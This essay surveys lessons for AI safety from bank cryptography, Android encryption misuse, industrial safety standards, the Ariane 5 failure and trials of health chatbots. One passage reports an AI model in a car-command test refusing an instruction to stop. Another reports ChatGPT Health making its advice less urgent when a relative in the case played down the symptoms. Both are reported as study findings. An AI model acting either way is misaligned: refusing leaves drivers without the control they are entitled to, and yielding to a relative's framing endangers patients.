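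American banks had more reason to look for faults, because federal rules required them to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. False claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. Anderson thought the rules had encouraged banks to invest in security. A hospital that has to pay for its AI note-taker's mistakes would also have a reason to look for them, though it might be tempted to hide what it found.

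### Threats that the cryptographers had missed

The banks made mistakes in using cryptography, but the experts had also failed to account for some important attacks. Kocher (1995) warned in *Announce*, a December message to an internet mailing list, that attackers could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages. Kocher released the draft before finishing the research, to alert people quickly.

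The full paper, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, explains the method. Schemes such as RSA raise a number to a secret power. In a simple version, the computer works through the binary digits of that power one at a time, squaring at every step and also multiplying only if the digit is 1. The time each step takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

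An attacker who has worked out the first few digits can simulate the calculation up to that point. The attacker then guesses the next digit, predicts how long that step would take for each message, and subtracts the prediction from the total time. A correct guess removes one source of variation, so the remaining times differ less from message to message, whereas an incorrect guess adds variation. Kocher tried this on an ordinary PC with 250 timings for each comparison, and the correct guess left less variation in 88 per cent of trials. After a wrong guess, later guesses stop reducing the variation, so the attacker can detect the error and go back.

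This attack did not break the mathematics of RSA. Under the usual definitions of security, the attacker could see messages but could not time the computer. Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the attacker can average them out over more measurements. Kocher recommended *blinding*. The computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers it is working on. Kocher acknowledged that even this was not a provable defence.

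Timing attacks are one kind of *side-channel attack*, which exploits physical traces of a calculation, such as the time or electricity it uses. In a *fault attack*, the attacker makes the device miscalculate and studies the result. Koblitz and Menezes describe how a defence against timing attacks can help such an attacker. Suppose a programmer adds dummy multiplications so that 0s and 1s in the secret key take equally long to process. If the attacker disrupts a dummy multiplication, the answer is still correct, which reveals that the digit was 0. Their earlier paper, *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), concludes that even elegant definitions of security leave out many kinds of attack.

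Gaikwad uses this history to argue that AI testing needs evaluators from outside the developers' community. He says cryptographers missed the new attacks because of their mathematical training, and that outsiders found them. But Anderson blamed secrecy and military habits for the mistakes he found, and Kocher worked for a company called Cryptography Research. The history better supports studying real machines than choosing evaluators with a particular background. For AI, it suggests that developers need to examine their own list of harms even if every hospital follows the instructions perfectly.

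### Encryption mistakes in Android apps

Twenty years after Anderson's survey, *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) checked how app programmers used encryption. Its program, CryptoLint, examines an app without running it, finding each call to the phone's encryption functions and tracing backwards through the code to see where the settings came from. If a key comes only from values written into the code, every copy of the app has the same key, and anyone who downloads the app can extract it.

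CryptoLint checked 11,748 apps against six rules that Egele and colleagues took from cryptographic theory and published recommendations. Of these apps, 10,327 (88 per cent) broke at least one rule. The table lists two ways of breaking the rule against ECB separately, and many apps appear in more than one row.

| Mistake | How it weakens protection | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode, chosen by the library | Repeated data remains visible | 5,656 |
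| The same key in every copy of the app | Anyone can extract the key | 3,644 |
| ECB mode, chosen by the programmer | Repeated data remains visible | 2,000 |
| A fixed starting value in CBC, a mode that links each block to the one before | Identical messages look identical | 1,932 |
| Fewer than 1,000 rounds of processing to turn a password into a key | Attackers can test guesses cheaply | 1,636 |
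| A fixed seed for the random-number generator | Attackers may predict the "random" numbers | 1,629 |
| A fixed "salt", the value mixed with a password | Attackers can prepare their guesses in advance | 1,574 |

The most common mistake, using ECB mode, came largely from the designers of Android's encryption library. The library defaulted to ECB when a programmer asked for AES without naming a mode, and the documentation did not mention this. Almost half the apps used ECB for that reason, including some whose programmers probably thought that choosing a strong cipher was enough.

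The programmer of one password manager, which had at least 100,000 installations, struggled to encrypt passwords securely. The first version used ECB and put two random bytes in front of each password, which hid repetition only in the first block. A later version used CBC with a fixed starting value. After two years of development, the app used random starting values, but they came from a generator unsuitable for cryptography.

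### How dangerous the mistakes were

Some of the mistakes exposed real data. Egele and colleagues extracted the key from a game with at least 50 million installations and decrypted its network traffic. But breaking a rule does not always put anyone at risk, and CryptoLint could not determine what each programmer was trying to protect.

Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, used a different checker on 936 open-source Java programs, mostly run by professionals. Of the 210 that used encryption functions, 185 had at least one reported misuse, again 88 per cent. The agreement with Egele's figure is partly a coincidence, because the two checkers applied different rules. Wickert and colleagues rated 43 per cent of the 2,695 misuses as highly severe, such as predictable keys and outdated protection for internet connections. They judged severity by the type of mistake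 and did not attack the programs. The reported misuses also include false alarms.

They then examined 157 of the reports by hand. They could not judge 31, and about three-quarters of the rest were technically correct. Some of the correct reports described weaknesses that were harmless. For example, one program used MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can now make two files with the same MD5 fingerprint, but the program used MD5 only to check that data had not changed while it was running.

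Wickert and colleagues also reported 55 misuses to the programs' maintainers and heard back about 22. The maintainers fixed one and saw no need to act on 15, saying, for example, that the code produced test data or never reached customers. They knew context that the checker lacked, but they also had a reason to avoid extra work, so their replies don't establish how many of the 15 were harmless.

*Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, reports larger problems in three later checkers. One checker gave 1,510 warnings about too few rounds of password processing, and 95 per cent of them were false because the checker confused different values stored under the same name. It also gave at least 2,602 warnings about ordinary random numbers in code that didn't need secrecy, such as screen animations. Even the ECB encryption mode has legitimate uses, since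 programmers can build safer modes from it.

Chen and colleagues think CryptoLint's rules, which later checkers adopted, are too strict in similar ways, though they did not test CryptoLint itself. The 88 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many apps were dangerous, though nobody has measured by how much. It is better evidence that programmers often did not meet the conditions under which cryptographers had proved their methods secure.

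### Safer defaults, sealed modules and automatic checks

Anderson thought manufacturers had sold banks the wrong products. IBM's early equipment performed the encryption but left each bank to write the software that managed its keys. He suggested that manufacturers either design products that ordinary computer staff could manage, or train and certify the customer's staff, or send their own people to run the system.

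Security modules were an attempt at the first remedy, and their record was mixed. At least 1,000 American banks did their own processing, but only 300 of them had installed modules by late 1990. Some modules generated keys from the time of day, which left about a million possible keys instead of 72 quadrillion. Modules could also warn that someone was experimenting with the keys, but few banks had written the software to pass the warning on. Branch managers often gave both halves of a key to the maintenance engineer because they disliked waiting, which defeated the purpose of splitting it.

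Governments certified security products on the assumption that customers would install and run them almost without error. Anderson compared this to approving a Boeing 747 as a training aircraft for beginners. He wanted the certifiers to test whether people with the skill stated in the specification could operate the equipment, and to require customers to report incidents afterwards. That would also have forced manufacturers to write down the conditions of use their safety claims depended on.

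Changing a software library can help without any effort from app programmers. Egele and colleagues suggested replacing ECB as the default encryption mode, or making programmers name a mode. But even a library with a good default cannot stop a programmer from writing a secret key into the app. Only 3,033 apps in their study broke the ECB rule and no other, so even if ECB had disappeared entirely, 7,294 apps (62 per cent) would still have broken at least one rule.

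Android's designers did make one of the other mistakes harmless. Programmers could once make the random number generator's output predictable by giving it a fixed seed. From version 4.2, released after Egele's team had collected its apps, the default generator combined the programmer's seed with its own randomness. Chen and colleagues report that from Android 7 onwards a fixed seed never makes the output predictable. This is good evidence that redesign can remove a danger, though it doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. But the new generator had a bug until version 4.4, and a fault in a shared library can affect many apps at once.

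Sharing code can also make repairs more efficient. *CRYLOGGER* (Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues, 2021) cites research that traced up to 90 per cent of encryption mistakes in Android apps to code from other companies. Fixing one popular component could repair many apps, if their programmers install the new version. The paper also cites an experiment in which prompts towards safer choices helped programmers significantly, and a study that attributed mistakes more to complicated libraries than to programmers' lack of security knowledge.

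Piccolboni and colleagues built a checker that records the settings an app uses as it runs. This avoids false alarms about code that never runs, but can miss mistakes in parts of the app the test does not reach. They analysed 1,780 apps and reported the most serious problems to 306 developers, of whom only 10 replied. A checker does little good if nobody acts on the results, so Egele's suggestion that app stores run one before accepting an app seems more promising than emailing developers.

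App programmers handled encryption better when cryptographers and library designers left them fewer decisions to get wrong. An AI developer could similarly supply a hospital with the note-taker set to produce only drafts and to mark every dose for checking, along with test software that cannot report a pass after too few recordings. The comparison is weaker for settings that depend on the kind of work, because a safe default for encryption suits most apps, while a safe default for a hospital may be wrong for a school. The developer would also need to hear about failures on the wards, since its test software would cover only dangers the developer already knew about.

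## Industrial safety standards and the loss of Ariane 5

Anderson wanted makers of security equipment to write down the conditions their safety claims depended on. Suppliers of electronics for factories, trains and cars do this routinely. Standards in those industries set out which safety checks the supplier of a part must make and which fall to the company that builds the part into a machine.

### A general standard for safety electronics

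The International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard, IEC 61508, covers electronics that people rely on to prevent accidents, such as emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and crane load indicators. A typical system has a sensor, a controller and a device that the controller operates, such as a valve.

Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis to decide what the system has to do, and then a risk assessment to decide how reliably it has to do it. In an example from IEC (2022), a pressure vessel could burst, so a valve must open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. The valve system must also reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail at most once in 150 emergencies. If an unprotected vessel would burst once in ten years, a protected one would burst once in 1,500 years.

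IEC 61508 has four bands for such requirements, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

| Level | Risk reduction | Accident that would otherwise happen every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | Every 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | Every 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Every 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | Every 100,000 to 1 million years |

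A safety level applies to a specific job, such as keeping a particular vessel from bursting. Strictly speaking, a valve on a warehouse shelf has no safety level, because nobody knows yet what it will protect.

Non-electronic safeguards can provide part of the risk reduction a plant needs. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia gives the example of mechanical relief valves. If a plant needs to reduce risk by a factor of 1,500 and a relief valve provides a factor of 10, the electronics have to provide the remaining factor of 150. The two factors can be multiplied only if the safeguards do not fail for the same reason.

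In the 1970s, designers worried mainly about components wearing out at random. As systems became more complex, mistakes in specifications, software and maintenance became a bigger concern. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44 per cent of them mainly to the specification. Another 21 per cent came from design or installation, so almost two-thirds of the incidents came from faults introduced before the systems entered service. Changes made later caused another 20 per cent.

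Testing alone is a poor defence against such mistakes. By the rule of three, 450 clean trials would support the valve's figure of 1 in 150, but only for the conditions tested. IEC 61508 therefore also has rules about the competence of staff, each stage of work from first concept to modification, and how independent the assessors must be.

### What the car industry changed

Several industries have their own versions of IEC 61508, the general standard. IEC publishes those for process plants, machinery and nuclear power, and CENELEC, a European committee, publishes those for railways. Cars have ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) as an adaptation of IEC 61508. Where a sector standard exists, it takes precedence over the general one, according to *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*.

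One difference is how engineers decide which level a system needs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the general standard that covers this decision, gives examples of numerical and descriptive methods. The choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

ISO 26262 prescribes one method, in which engineers rate how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and whether the driver or other people could still avoid harm. The three ratings together give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The third rating is called *controllability*. One of the optional methods in the general standard also includes whether people can escape the danger, but the car industry made the question compulsory.

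Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard by itself on a motorway. The injuries could be fatal and motorway driving is common, so if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could cope, the level is D. If engineers limit the braking force so that at least 90 per cent could cope, the level falls to C, and at 99 per cent it falls to B. Considering whether drivers could cope makes sense for a car with a driver. It is less useful in a chemical plant, where nobody beside a bursting vessel could react in time to avoid harm, or for a driverless car, which has no one at the wheel to correct the fault.

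### Parts for a machine nobody has chosen yet

A chipmaker may design one chip for ten carmakers before any of them has designed the car. ISO 26262 allows for this with the *safety element out of context*, a part that a supplier develops for safety-related use without knowing the vehicle. The supplier guesses what the vehicle will require and records the guesses as *assumptions of use*, which are conditions that must hold where the part is used for an earlier safety result to remain valid. The company that installs the part has to check each assumption. For example, the American chipmaker Microchip tells customers in a safety manual that they must fulfil every assumption it lists.

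Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, examine two wheel loaders, construction vehicles with a bucket on a lifting arm. Both use the same software component, which moves the arm to a stored position when the driver presses a button. If the arm moves unexpectedly, it could hit someone. If a hydraulic hose leaks while the component keeps driving the arm, the oil could form a mist and catch fire.

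The component comes with contracts, each guaranteeing what it will do if certain assumptions about the vehicle hold. One guarantee is that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians of the stored position, which is 12 centimetres on an arm three metres long. This assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and that moving the arm adds an error of at most 0.01. The component itself may add another 0.01. With a cheaper sensor that could be wrong by 0.05 radians, the arm might stop 21 centimetres away, even though the software had done exactly what its supplier promised.

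The two machines meet the assumptions differently:

| Assumption | Large loader, on closed sites | Small loader, also used in public places |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle maker sets the speed above which the component switches off at 20 km/h or less | Set at 20 km/h | Set at 10 km/h |
| The component stops after 1 to 1.2 times the longest time the arm needs to rise | 10 to 12 seconds | About 5 to 6 seconds |
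| The sensor and the arm are accurate enough | Not met | Met with a better sensor and a check on the stored position |

The large loader does not meet the last assumption, but its work needs little precision and the site is closed to the public. Its engineers therefore treat accuracy as a quality issue and leave it out of the safety argument. The same failure would be dangerous on the small loader, so its engineers bought better parts. The supplier could not have made either decision, because it did not know where the machines would work.

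A time limit that is harmless on the large loader can be hazardous on the small one. An engineer who copied the 11-second limit to the small loader would let the arm push against a leaking hose for at least five seconds too long. When an assumption fails, Šljivo and colleagues advise engineers to redesign the vehicle around the part, change the part or choose another. If they change the part, they have to reassess all its contracts.

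A supplier can also leave an assumption out of the contract. Šljivo and colleagues give the example of a timing guarantee that depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. If the contract does not mention compiler settings, the integrator has no reason to check them. Adjustable software adds to the problem. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas warns that the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of settings. One option in ISO 26262 is to verify only the configuration used in the actual product.

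### How Ariane 5 was lost

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, exploded fifteen years before the first edition of ISO 26262 because its builders had not checked an assumption of this kind. It took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

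The software ran in the inertial reference system, a device that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One function aligned the device before lift-off. On Ariane 4, that function kept running for 50 seconds after the device entered flight mode, so that engineers could restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and did not require the feature, but its builders kept it because they preferred not to change software that worked.

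The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, based on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted the value to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the value stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after ignition. The function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

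The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. This is sensible if the hardware has broken and a spare can take over. The rocket carried a spare, but it ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

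### The unprotected variable and the missing test

The engineers had considered this type of error and found seven variables that might overflow during conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer within 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

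Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to this decision, but the reason was not recorded in the source code. The Inquiry Board concluded that the volume of other documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, and the supplier followed that specification.

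Engineers could have caught the error in a ground test by mounting the device on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals that matched the new flight path. The supplier tested the device rigorously in other respects, but nobody ran that test, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory.

Simulations of complete flights could also have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real guidance electronics in them, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model instead, partly because the electronics were thought to have proved themselves in their own tests. The board accepted the technical arguments for the change, including limits on the precision of the simulated signals, but thought it risky to rely on separate tests, or on Ariane 4's record, for equipment essential to the mission.

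The board also noted that the device's specification did not state its operating limits. A "declaration of limitation" would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory, and the board wanted one for every mission-critical device. It recommended that engineers search all flight software for unstated assumptions, compare them with the restrictions on each piece of equipment, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

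A declaration would have helped only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's flight path. That comparison required knowledge of the software, which the supplier had, and of how fast the rocket would move, which its designers had. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its response to the inquiry, the European Space Agency promised that equipment makers would report how their devices behaved normally and when they failed, and that the rocket's designers would tell them how the rocket would use the devices in flight.

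### AI models as parts

Several recent papers apply similar methods to AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls the developer's work on a general model "upstream" and the work of building it into a particular system "downstream". It compares general tests of an AI model to the analysis of a safety element out of context, since both happen before anyone knows the final use. It suggests that developers describe the ways a model tends to go wrong, so that downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in their own systems.

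One example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. A developer might warn that the model can fail when conditions differ from its training data, but that is too vague for a carmaker to act on. The carmaker's engineers would have to ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, because smaller signs are harder to detect from a distance.

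The paper proposes dividing supervision in a similar way. Transport or health regulators would oversee uses in their own fields. National AI regulators would advise them, oversee direct uses of general models such as attempts to influence elections, and watch for dangers that cross sectors, such as a simultaneous failure of the booking systems for every form of transport.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws the boundary more sharply. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp builds on an agent from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. RobotCorp argues that its own configured version is safe and relies on the underlying model "as supplied". It also records how the system may change while the safety claim is in force. But the strength of its argument is limited by what RobotCorp knows about the underlying model.

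*CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components, replaces fixed guarantees with probabilities for each situation. Imagine a pedestrian detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 on wet nights. If a tenth of its encounters happen on wet nights, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

or about 1 in 5,300. In a city where half the encounters happen on wet nights, the same detector misses about 1 in 1,800. The supplier can measure the rates for each situation, and the carmaker can supply the mix. CUBICS also expresses how uncertain both sets of figures are and updates them while the system is running. Unlike a general benchmark score, these figures let a buyer calculate the risk in its own setting, provided that the situations on the list are the ones that matter.

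### Conditions that nobody knows to list

That proviso leads to the main objection. Engineers must be able to name and check an assumption of use, but nobody can yet list all the conditions that affect how an AI model behaves. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the horizontal bias had one limit, and anyone with the trajectory could have calculated whether the rocket would exceed it.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the car standard's development process assumes engineers can fully specify what a component should do. A machine-learning component instead learns from examples, which are always incomplete. The testing company UL describes a vehicle that fails to detect an animal because the training data contained none of that kind, though an engineer who had thought of the animal could have added it.

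General-purpose models make the list longer and give the buyer less information for writing it. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, note that a carmaker cannot control how an AI company trains its model and can see little of how the model works. They cite a 2023 finding that further training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, can change a model in unintended ways. The buyer can also make an old list obsolete by giving the system new tools or instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such changes alter what a system can do, so test results for one configuration may not apply to another.

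Feakins and colleagues, who include an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover, tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken words into commands for a car. Each model received the same 30 commands for motorways, junctions and parking. Some responded in under a tenth of a second, while some of the more capable ones took many seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres for every second of delay.

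One model refused an instruction to stop. A carmaker can specify a maximum response time and test for it, and newer models may be faster. But the carmaker is much less likely to think of requiring that the model not refuse to stop, because conventional brakes cannot refuse. Feakins and colleagues interpret the refusal as a conflict between the caution that AI companies train into their models and the obedience needed in a car. They ran the experiment to show that such failures exist, and testing 30 commands per model gives little indication of how often they would happen on the road.

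Adding a second model to check the first may not help much. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* warns that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar weaknesses, much as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed on the same number.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron, because software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. For many safety-critical jobs, it recommends simpler models or other technology that engineers can analyse. This is good advice for steering a car, but less convincing for jobs such as drafting medical notes, if a person actually checks the output before it is used.

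The objection means that nobody can promise a model is safe whenever the listed conditions hold, but the list is still useful because many failures come from conditions that somebody already knows about. The supplier of a hospital's note-taker could state that its tests used English recordings with one speaker at a time, that the model has not changed since, and that a doctor must read every draft. A hospital where relatives often join the consultation would see that it does not meet the first condition. It could then ask for new tests, give each speaker a microphone or keep the software out of those consultations. To catch problems caused by conditions missing from the list, it would still need to test the software on its own recordings and log the errors that doctors find.

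Standards bodies have only begun to work out how to write such lists for AI. ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections in it on whether a system does what people intend, the problem behind the refusal to stop. ISO/IEC has a broader specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

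## Chatbots that give health advice

The maker of a medical chatbot has to assume that people will tell it what matters about their symptoms and understand its reply. That assumption now affects many people. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

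Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested the assumption in a randomised experiment. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots.)

### An experiment with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

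The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants imagined the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

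The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a condition correctly. The groups did not differ significantly in the care they chose, so the chatbots gave people no measurable help with the decision that matters most for safety. About 43 per cent of these choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

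### Where the conversations failed

Much of the models' knowledge never reached the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

One reason was that participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

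People may not know which details a doctor would want, and may not remember them. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 people, seven were unsure of details such as when their symptoms had started or how often they occurred. Six realised midway through a conversation that they had left something out.

More was lost after the chatbot replied. It mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. In participants' final lists, the share was only slightly higher, at 38.7 per cent, so they were not much better at picking out the relevant suggestions.

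The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

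### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were almost unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

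The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right care 57.3 per cent of the time, well above the human results. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing care, people scored only two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

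The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Real participants varied far more, because they left out different details and drew different conclusions from the same advice. A model playing a patient has the whole case in its instructions, so it probably also describes the case more completely than a person would.

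OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations would avoid part of this problem, since real users wrote the messages. But a replay ends with the new model's reply, so it cannot show whether the user picks the right suggestion from a list or goes to hospital.

The experiment has limits too. Participants received £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. The experiment also used models available in the autumn of 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help users. They want developers to test such systems with real users before releasing them. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, their senior author compared this testing to clinical trials of new medicines.

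### Trials of newer systems

A better chatbot could ask for the missing details. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users who had symptoms of their own, randomly assigning each to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28 per cent more accurate on average. Asking a doctor's standard questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

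Clinicians who read the same transcripts were less accurate than SymptomAI, but they could not ask their own questions. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The study also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a recent model. The study is good evidence that interviewing gets more information out of patients, but because it scored the chatbot's list rather than what people did next, it leaves open whether they would make better use of the answer.

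Other tests have used newer products, but without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52 per cent of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases of failing lungs or a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent.

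OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use and that it continually updates the model, according to NDTV. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) similarly attributes part of the failure to the test's exam-like format. That objection is reasonable, but Bean's results suggest that a more realistic format could also make the figures worse. Newer models still have the problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but that it and two other models made major safety errors.

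Trials in clinics come closer to measuring real outcomes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history before a specialist appointment. Its developers designed it with local staff and patients. In a randomised trial with 2,069 patients, PreA shortened consultations from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. The local design also worked better than further training the same model on local conversations. These are benefits for the clinic, though, and shorter appointments are not necessarily safer.

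A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics did measure harm, though the AI advised clinical staff instead of patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Treatment failures were so rare that the trial could not establish whether the AI helped, even with 9,691 patients.

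Testing chatbots with patients can be dangerous, so some researchers supervise it closely. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients described their problem to Google's AMIE chatbot up to five days before an urgent care visit. A doctor watched every conversation live, with instructions to interrupt if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice could cause harm. This protects patients, but it takes a doctor's time for every test, and a chatbot that is safe under supervision may not be safe without it.

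### What clinicians can put in a benchmark

The best-known health benchmarks now use far more medical expertise than exam questions do. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations in which the model must write the next reply. A group of 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets, and then

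score = points earned ÷ highest possible points

Suppose the doctors give 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for suggesting an indigestion tablet. A reply that recommends both the ambulance and the tablet but doesn't ask when the pain began scores 2 out of 15, or 13 per cent.

GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean's experiment, scored 32 per cent on HealthBench. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent when the benchmark launched, and GPT-5 scored 67 per cent three months later. GPT-5 scored 46 per cent on the 1,000 hardest conversations.

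Stanford University's MedHELM covers a wider range of hospital work. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to define 121 tasks in five categories: supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, assisting research, and handling administration. The first version used 35 benchmarks to test models on these tasks. In one, models turn transcripts of consultations into notes. A jury of AI models grades the open-ended answers.

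In the 2025 MedHELM paper, DeepSeek R1 came first among nine models, winning 66 per cent of its comparisons with the others. Models generally did best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between clinicians and the jury of AI models that graded answers was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. So the jury was about as reliable as a single clinician, but the clinicians often disagreed about what made a good answer.

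These benchmarks close part of the gap that Bean and colleagues found. HealthBench rewards a model for asking about missing symptoms, which could have helped the participant with gallstones. But the user's messages are fixed, and nobody has to act on the reply. Benchmarks also begin after someone has put the problem into words, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap".

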